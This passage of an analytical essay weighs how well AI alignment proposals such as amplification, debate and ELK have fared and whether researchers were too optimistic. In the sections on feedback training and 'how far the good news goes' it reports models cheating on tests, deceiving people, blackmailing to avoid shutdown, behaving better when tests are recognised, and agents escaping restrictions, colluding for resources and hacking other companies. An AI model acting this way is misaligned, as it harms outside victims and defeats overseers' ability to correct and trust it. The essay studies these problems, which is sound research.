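These four proposals are famous partly because of their problems. A written record long enough to follow for years consists largely of objections and replies, and a method that developers simply adopt produces fewer of them, so the sample favors proposals that ran into difficulty. RAND's sample had the opposite bias, since it left out designs that firms had abandoned. But the four records also exclude ideas that were quickly refuted, which makes alignment look easier than it is.

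The records aren't independent either. Christiano co-wrote the founding papers on amplification, debate and ELK, and each of the three influenced the others. If his first impressions tend to be too hopeful, or if he is unusually good at finding flaws, that would affect three of the four records. The sample is probably closer to two independent cases than to four for estimating how proposals usually fare.

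The most important missing case is training from human feedback, which Christiano also helped invent. In the usual version, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the main model is trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. Developers have added written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, that describe how a model should behave. Christiano used a form of feedback training as his first example of an algorithm that fails on paper. He ruled it out in the first round of his method, but developers went on to use it for nearly every leading chatbot.

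It has coped with some difficulties that people expected to be severe. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that in 2019 Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun, three of the best-known AI researchers, were debating whether AI could ever be made to understand human values. The most impressive systems of the time had learned by playing millions of games against themselves, which involves no human values. Language models learn from human writing, so they already have a good idea of what "helpful" and "harmful" mean before anyone gives them feedback.

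In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic revisits three dangers. The table gives the chance he assigned in early 2024 to each one being catastrophic.

| Danger | Chance in early 2024 | What he reported in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned model by itself | 5–10% | Hadn't happened, and he lowered the chance to 1–5% |
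| Training with rewards brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Had happened, but in forms that people could easily detect |
| Long training on real-world tasks produces an agent that seeks power | 20–25% | Barely tested, because developers had done little training of this kind |

Hubinger thought most current models were pretty well aligned, but he was still very worried because he didn't think anyone had yet encountered the hard part of the problem. People could still check a model's work by reading it, and misaligned models often wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning. A reply to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* disputes the claim that there had been little evidence about the hard parts. It argues that today's models show that intelligence doesn't always look like ruthless optimisation, and that reward training selects for ruthlessness only weakly.

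### How far the good news goes

The strongest optimistic case from inside a laboratory is probably *Alignment is not solved* (2026) by Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. In early 2025, several models that had gone through a lot of reward training were cheating on tests and deceiving people, and most were willing to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. This made Leike nervous enough to write an internal memo, which he says didn't age well. Anthropic measured the problem by having one AI try to provoke another into misbehaving while a third judged the results. Scores improved a lot within six months, and fairly simple additions to the training data reduced blackmail and similar behaviour to essentially zero in these tests.

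The models might have behaved well only because they recognised the tests. If so, a model that recognised them less often should misbehave more. Leike's team found a set of training data that made one model much more likely to notice when it was being tested. After they removed the data, the model noticed less often and also misbehaved less. This is decent evidence, though from only one model, that much of the improvement was real.

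This looks like the reverse of the planning fallacy, because a well-informed person expected trouble and the fix took less work than that person expected. *Have we already lost?* (2026), written that spring, likewise found that practical alignment methods had kept working at higher levels of capability than some people expected. It reported no sign of models coherently pursuing goals of their own, and no attempts to sabotage the laboratories.

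The summer was much worse. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount that AI agents began escaping their restrictions inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents had worked together to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access. These writers are committed pessimists, but the hacking isn't in dispute, and OpenAI has acknowledged it. It shows that low scores for misbehaviour in tests didn't establish how large groups of agents would behave. It doesn't prove that the agents had lasting goals of their own, since cheating on a task may explain most of it. In his November interview with Patel, Christiano put the risk of AI taking over within a year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent.

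Feedback training has therefore worked better than its failure on paper suggested, but mostly on problems that people can see. Researchers at Anthropic make the same distinction in work on automating alignment research, between failures such as deception, for which public tests exist, and hard-to-supervise tasks such as scalable oversight and ELK. Leike likewise says his team spent much of 2025 on scalable oversight for difficult tasks with no clear right answer, and made little progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety group, told Transformer that simple oversight methods had worked better than he expected, though he thinks a lot will break once models are far more capable than people.

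The four proposals are a poor sample of alignment methods in general, and a forecast based on them would have been too pessimistic about feedback training in 2025. They are a fairer sample of methods for judging work that people can't check, where the optimists report much less success.

Leike hopes to avoid solving that problem directly by building a model about as good at alignment research as his own team, checking its work while people can still follow it, and letting it work out how to align its successors. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) disagrees that current alignment is good enough for AI to take over the research, and lists dishonesty and reward hacking among the problems not yet fully solved. A reader of Leike's essay objected more specifically that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas thousands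 of copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. Amplification has the same weakness, because asking two copies the same question in different ways catches an error only if they don't both make it.

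## Whether the difficulties could have been predicted

Predicting that a plan will run into trouble is much easier than predicting what the trouble will be. In 2018, anyone who knew how research usually goes could have said that debate would meet a serious problem. Saying that an honest debater might need too much computing power took some understanding of the theory. To describe an obfuscated argument, someone would have had to find the flaw two years before Barnes and her colleagues did. The dates and wording of early warnings matter because people who only forecast trouble often get credit for foreseeing the specific flaw.

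### When people first described each difficulty

The table gives the earliest known statement of each main difficulty, and when the people behind the proposal accepted it.

| Difficulty | Earliest known statement | Acceptance by the proposal's authors |
|---|---|---|
| An indifferent agent neglects its shutdown button | 2015, in *Corrigibility* | 2015, with Armstrong as a co-author |
| Amplification misses some of what a network learns from data | 2016, in Wei Dai's comments about translation | By early 2019, and at length in 2020 |
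| Good play in a debate can take too much computing power | 2018, in the paper that proposed debate | 2018 |
| Liars can often exploit this in ordinary arguments | 2020, in the report on obfuscated arguments | 2020 |
| A model may report what people would believe, not what it knows | 2020, in Christiano's essay on inaccessible information | 2020, a year before the ELK report |
| Some of a model's behaviour has no explanation inside the model | Before 2025, in discussions at ARC | 2025, when a researcher conceded that realistic uses can't avoid it |

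Only amplification shows a long delay. In 2016 Dai used translation to question whether amplification could match ordinary training. When he and Christiano returned to the example in 2018, the difficulty was that skilled translators can't explain how they translate, so nobody can split the job into parts. Christiano replied that copying a human skill was a different kind of problem, outside the scope of his project and not particularly important. Two years later he used translation as his own leading example, though by then the network had learned the language from raw text and nobody on the team spoke it. Dai wasn't sure how closely the two versions were connected.

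Dai had therefore found roughly the right area about four years early, but not the exact flaw. Christiano considered the warning but set it aside because he was only trying to match certain training methods. A proposer can avoid nearly any objection by narrowing the proposal like this, so a reader in 2018 would have been wise to list everything Christiano ruled out of scope.

By his own account, Christiano changed his mind before the 2020 essay. He said that essay covered the same hard cases as one he had written roughly 18 months earlier. Until mid-2017, he had thought something like amplification might work without too many big changes. But he also said he could always describe some way it might fail, except perhaps when he was halfway through writing up an early version.

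Irving and colleagues listed ten reasons to worry about debate in the paper that proposed it. One was that no practical system can play perfectly, so the outcome depends on how debaters behave when they play fairly well. They hoped such debaters would miss some arguments without deliberately misleading the judge, but admitted this was "far from a solid argument".

Another worry that Irving and colleagues raised came closer to the flaw that Barnes later found. Suppose two debaters disagree about a random process, such as where someone will end up after a thousand steps, each left or right depending on a coin toss. The dishonest debater claims that the person will end up a thousand steps to the left. The judge can check any single step and find nothing odd, because half of all steps go left. The honest debater could point out that left and right steps should roughly balance, but Irving and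 colleagues doubted that every false account could be exposed this way. If the question specifies every coin toss in advance, the theorem still holds, but they thought real models probably couldn't learn to play that version.

In an obfuscated argument, every step looks fine but the conclusion is false. Barnes and Christiano claimed only one new finding in 2020, that dishonest debaters can often construct such arguments in ordinary language and make them hard to tell from honest ones. Nobody, including their own team, seems to have predicted this.

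Irving and colleagues also anticipated judge hacking in their 2018 paper. They warned that training a model to be convincing "sounds similar to training for deception", and suggested keeping statements short so that a debater would need many of them to manipulate the judge. Google DeepMind similarly capped the length of the critic's arguments in 2026. But Irving and colleagues expected a debater's opponent to expose any attempt at manipulation, whereas in the 2026 experiments the opponent itself manipulated the judge.

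These were good predictions, but a list of ten worries is likely to contain a few that come true. Others have mattered less so far, such as the fear that two honest debaters would forget how to catch lies, making lying a winning strategy again. The list also didn't indicate which worry to investigate first. Christiano was still too optimistic after writing it, as he and Barnes later admitted. The students in the thesis study were also too optimistic, even when asked for worst-case dates.

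Utility indifference is the proposal whose exact flaw would have been easiest to find early. Armstrong's 2010 formula already implied that the agent would neglect its shutdown button, but nobody had a reason to check for this until the 2015 paper required the agent to keep the button working.

### A prize for showing that the plan was doomed

In *prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach, iterated amplification, was doomed. Entrants had until 20 April and could submit work they had already published. He would pick one to three favourites, perhaps with other people's help, and did not promise that his decisions would be defensible.

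Christiano already knew of many possible problems. He most wanted arguments for why each natural repair would fail. He accepted strange assumptions because he hoped for a method that would work even under extremely pessimistic ones. One reader asked how anybody could rule out every possible repair when the problem had no precise definition. Christiano said he didn't expect a proof, only informal reasoning toward that conclusion.

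His post listed ways the approach might fail. Some important parts of thinking might be too big to learn safely from a person and impossible to split up safely. Errors might grow uncontrollably with each round. Corrigibility might be incoherent or too hard to learn. Informed oversight might be impossible even if amplification worked well.

Christiano had planned to protect the team against manipulative messages by letting each member see only a small part of any input. Dai doubted that a model could learn to be corrigible from people who each saw so little, and won $5,000 for points about this problem.

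Eric Langlois won $3,000 for arguing that this protection would be weaker than it looked. A team flexible enough to answer general questions could probably carry out any computer program, one small step per person. An attacker could hide a program in the input, and the team would run it without any member noticing. Hackers who can't add code to a system already do something similar by making it run fragments of its own code in an order they choose. William Saunders added that members who see only small pieces are also less likely to spot an attack. Saunders won the remaining $2,000 for a post explaining a constraint on the design. Christiano valued the post more as a clarification than as a new observation.

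Other entries covered much of the later debate. Stuart Armstrong argued that corrigibility makes no sense without a full understanding of human values and is redundant once we have one. Another entrant said the proposal looked like a human organisation, advised Christiano to study how organisations fail, and warned that a misunderstanding at any level could be fatal. Wentworth made a similar comparison four years later. Someone else argued that mistakes would compound because each round introduces questions unlike those the model has trained on. Christiano agreed with the basic point but thought this problem looked significantly easier than the whole alignment problem.

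Dai also asked whether amplification could reproduce creative insight, such as a solution that comes to someone after months of thought. People can't observe how they reach such insights, so they can't split the process into steps. Christiano saw this as the same problem as translation. He argued that if ordinary reward training can produce creativity, amplification can too, by starting with small searches and building up to bigger ones.

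Dai answered with an example about finding strings of digits. In it, the model learns from short strings that the first digit nearly always follows a simple rule. Copies working on longer strings can't inspect what they have learned to find that rule, so they may have to start the search again. Saunders suggested asking the model how likely each part of the search was to contain a solution, which would help with some rules but perhaps not all.

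Of these criticisms, the one about translation and insight held up best. Christiano did not single it out when he awarded the prize, but a closely related problem led him to conclude that amplification alone was unlikely to be a complete solution. Errors also compounded, as predicted, in OpenAI's summaries of books. One entrant claimed that training would need years of full-time work by many experts. The loop's first experiment suggests this was too pessimistic, although it used a program in place of the experts. Langlois's attack and Dai's winning point remain untested, because nobody built the kind of team they described.

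Christiano predicted the difficulties at least as well as the contest entrants did. His own list included informed oversight and thinking that nobody can break into smaller parts, which became the central problems of his next three years. He could therefore say which problems would probably be difficult, but neither he nor the contest established which of several obstacles would prove impossible to overcome.

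During the contest, he also said he would feel "way more pessimistic about the scheme" if someone convinced him that the method stopped scaling at a certain point. In 2020 he described such a point himself, but said he had not become more pessimistic. He seems to have ignored his own test, although his confidence may have fallen before the essay appeared, since he had been writing about the same cases since early 2019. Nobody can check, because in 2018 he didn't put a number on his confidence in amplification.

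### Why falling estimates don't prove bias

If Christiano had given numbers and they had fallen steadily, that still wouldn't show he had been too optimistic. Suppose a researcher gives a plan a 40 percent chance of working. A year of study has an 80 percent chance of turning up a flaw, which would lower the estimate to 30 percent. The estimate after a year without a flaw, x, has to make the average come out at today's figure:

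0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × x = 40%

If each year has an 80 percent chance of mildly bad news that lowers an estimate by 10 points, and a 20 percent chance of very good news that raises it by 40, the expected change is zero. Someone whose forecasts are fair in this sense will still be disappointed in most years.

If each plan of this kind has an 80 percent chance of disappointing, four independent plans would all disappoint about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). If the four proposals in the record are closer to two independent cases, the figure is 64 percent. The chance of an unbroken run of disappointments drops below 5 percent only when the run reaches 14. An observer who only counts the falls will therefore see bias where there may be none. A better test is whether the total size of the falls matches the total size of the rises over many forecasts.

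Forecasters can check for bias in advance by writing down how each possible outcome would change their estimate. Suppose a researcher gives a proposal a 40 percent chance of working, but also sees an 80 percent chance that a flaw will be found within a year, which would lower the estimate to 30 percent. If a year without a flaw would raise it only to 50 percent, the expected estimate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50%, or 34 percent. By the researcher's own reckoning, 40 percent is too optimistic, and the estimate should be 34 percent today.

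The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this rule in a 2023 essay about predictable changes of mind on AI risk. It limits how worried people can expect to become. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 10 percent chance can give at most a 20 percent chance to later raising that estimate to 50 percent, because 20 percent of 50 percent is 10 percent. Carlsmith had found that seeing capable AI systems alarmed him even though he had long expected them, which suggested that he had never quite believed his own forecasts at a gut level. An alignment researcher makes the same mistake by saying that every plan has serious flaws and then losing heart when an ordinary flaw turns up.

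### The odds that people gave

The table lists the main published odds for this line of work.

| When | Whose estimate | What it refers to | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Christiano | People solve alignment on paper, in advance | At least a third |
| Early 2021 | Christiano | Finding a strategy with no plausible story of failure | 25–50% |
| December 2021 | Christiano | ELK can be solved in the worst case | About 50% |
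| 2022 | Xu | A full worst-case solution to ELK | Perhaps a third |
| 2025, looking back | ARC staff, according to Matolcsi | ARC's ambitious plan succeeds | 10–20% |
| 2025 | Matolcsi | The same plan succeeds | About 0% |

The estimates are for different events, so although they seem to fall after 2021, this may not mean that anyone lost confidence. ARC's plan is only one way of solving the problem, so its chance of success should be lower than the chance of finding any solution. For example, if there is a one in three chance that ELK has a worst-case solution, and a 40 percent chance that ARC's plan would reach it if one exists, the plan's chance is about 13 percent, which is within the range Matolcsi reported. The two ELK estimates come closest to describing the same event, but they come from different people.

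The numbers are also imprecise. The 2019 estimate comes from *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview by AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI. Christiano said that all his numbers were "very made up" and would come out differently if he were asked again, and that his answers varied more from day to day than his views did. The move from "at least a third" to "25–50%" is too small to show that his views changed.

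By contrast, Christiano wrote in 2021 that the project had seemed much harder to him ten years earlier, and that he would have given it a much lower chance of success then. Since then he had come to believe that people could use AI assistants to judge work beyond their own ability, and he saw imitative generalisation as a plausible answer to the main remaining limit. This is his recollection and not a recorded forecast, so it deserves only a little weight, but it doesn't fit the idea that he began with high hopes and kept lowering them.

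Matolcsi's estimate of about zero shows how motives can affect such estimates. He compared ARC's work to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool, another laying the road in New York, and nobody knowing what would go in between. He admitted that zero might sound overconfident, but he felt the stakes were so high that if he raised it just to be modest, he would have to go back and work there. The staff who gave 10 to 20 percent were in the opposite position, since they had already chosen to work on the plan. Departures like his would leave a research group more hopeful than the evidence justifies, even if every member reasons fairly.

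### General pessimism and its record

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute can fairly claim to have predicted serious trouble, since they expected it from nearly every proposal. In 2021 Yudkowsky argued that any simple scheme concrete enough to code would by default produce a deceptive AI that resists correction. Christiano told AI Impacts that part of the institute's case was that building safe AI takes extra steps beyond building AI at all, and that large organisations working amid chaos will probably get some of those steps wrong. This is close to the reasoning behind the planning fallacy.

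A general prediction of failure deserves more credit the more the failures surprised everyone else. Suppose a pessimist gives each proposal a 5 percent chance of becoming a complete solution and an optimist gives it a one-in-three chance. A failure is 1.4 times as likely on the pessimist's view as on the optimist's (0.95 ÷ 0.67). Two independent failures favour the pessimist by about two to one, which is modest evidence, while a single success would favour the optimist by nearly seven to one. No proposal has become a complete solution so far, and debate and ELK are still open.

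Yudkowsky's record of predicting particular flaws is less clear. His main objection to amplification was that aligned components might combine into a harmful system, and nobody has confirmed or refuted it. Christiano had a different reason for setting amplification aside as a complete solution.

Christiano also disputed how much anyone can learn from a few failed attempts. He said he had worked a little on many problems without success and seen them solved after ten years of effort. In his experience, many algorithm problems made up at random turn out to be impossible, and most of the rest are solved within a year, a decade or at most a century, so cleanly stated problems are rarely both possible and extremely hard. He thought the pessimists could point to few real candidate solutions that had failed, and that some of the obstacles they considered solid had turned out to be avoidable.

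This answer was reasonable in 2019 but is weaker now, because the translation problem still has no full solution ten years after Dai's comments. In the answer's defence, only a handful of people have worked on the problem for most of that time, and alignment is much messier than the problems he was generalising from. He told the interviewers that messier problems are more likely to take a great deal of work.

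### The lesson from cryptography

Dai based his pessimism on the history of cryptography, which he knew well. He granted that good ideas can look hopeless at first, since public-key encryption is counterintuitive but works. But cryptographers needed decades to turn the vague idea of security into precise definitions. One definition requires that an attacker learn nothing about a message even if they can have any other message decrypted. People eventually broke all of the earliest deployed public-key systems, though later systems built on them.

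He expected alignment to be harder, because its concepts are less precise and its experiments more difficult to run. Researchers might end up with ideas that are nearly right and have no way to find the version that works. Those ideas could do harm if they made people feel safe enough to build more powerful AI. In the prize discussion, he raised this concern about amplification, which looks safe enough to tempt policymakers who regard the remaining problems as esoteric.

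In 2021 Dai asked Christiano why this history hadn't made him more pessimistic too. Christiano said he wasn't sure, but that he might change his mind if he studied cases where experts' analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways. His impression was that theorists can usually describe possible attacks on a system before anyone builds it, and that the attacks succeed because the builders have other priorities. He suggested testing this on SSH, a standard way of logging in to remote computers, by comparing a published security proof with the software people use. After skimming the proof, he guessed that its authors knew about the main attacks it didn't cover. He also doubted how well the comparison applied, because cryptographers have to defend against attackers who already exist, while alignment researchers are mostly trying not to create one.

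The history of debate partly supports both Christiano and Dai. As Christiano would expect, theorists had described the general weakness in 2018, long before anyone trained a model to argue in words. But they couldn't tell how easily a liar could exploit it until people tried, which is closer to Dai's view. The error in the 2025 theorem about prover-estimator debate, which a team of specialists missed, is a small example of the kind that Christiano said might change his mind. But other theorists fixed it within about a year, so it also shows that people can find such errors quickly once the claim is precise.

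### Planning a puzzle before touching it

Raymond Arnold, who helps run the forum LessWrong, has tried to teach this kind of foresight with a computer game. In *Baba Is You*, players solve each level by pushing words around to change the rules. Arnold asks people to study a level and write out a complete solution before they move, noting what they are assuming and how sure they are. Players who can't find a solution tend to settle on a plan that would work if some convenient assumption were true, and grow attached to it. When they try the plan, the assumption often turns out to be false.

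Similarly, in alignment, amplification assumed that people could split up any important problem, and debate assumed that an honest debater could find the flaw in a huge argument. But Arnold's exercises are informal, and puzzle designers choose levels where the obvious plan fails, so players probably do worse on those levels than on problems that weren't designed to fool them.

The exercises are equally good evidence against confident pessimism. Every level in the game has a solution, so a player who studies one for an hour and declares that nothing can work is always wrong. The hopeful player is wrong for much the same reason, since both assume that what they can't imagine isn't there. Alignment is not guaranteed to have a solution, so failing to see a solution or an obstacle doesn't justify confidence either way.

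Arnold's players put a probability on each assumption before testing it, which few people in the four records did. In his prize post, Christiano listed the assumptions his approach depended on and invited people to attack them. If he had also said how likely he thought each one was to fail, readers could now tell whether the problems with amplification surprised him.
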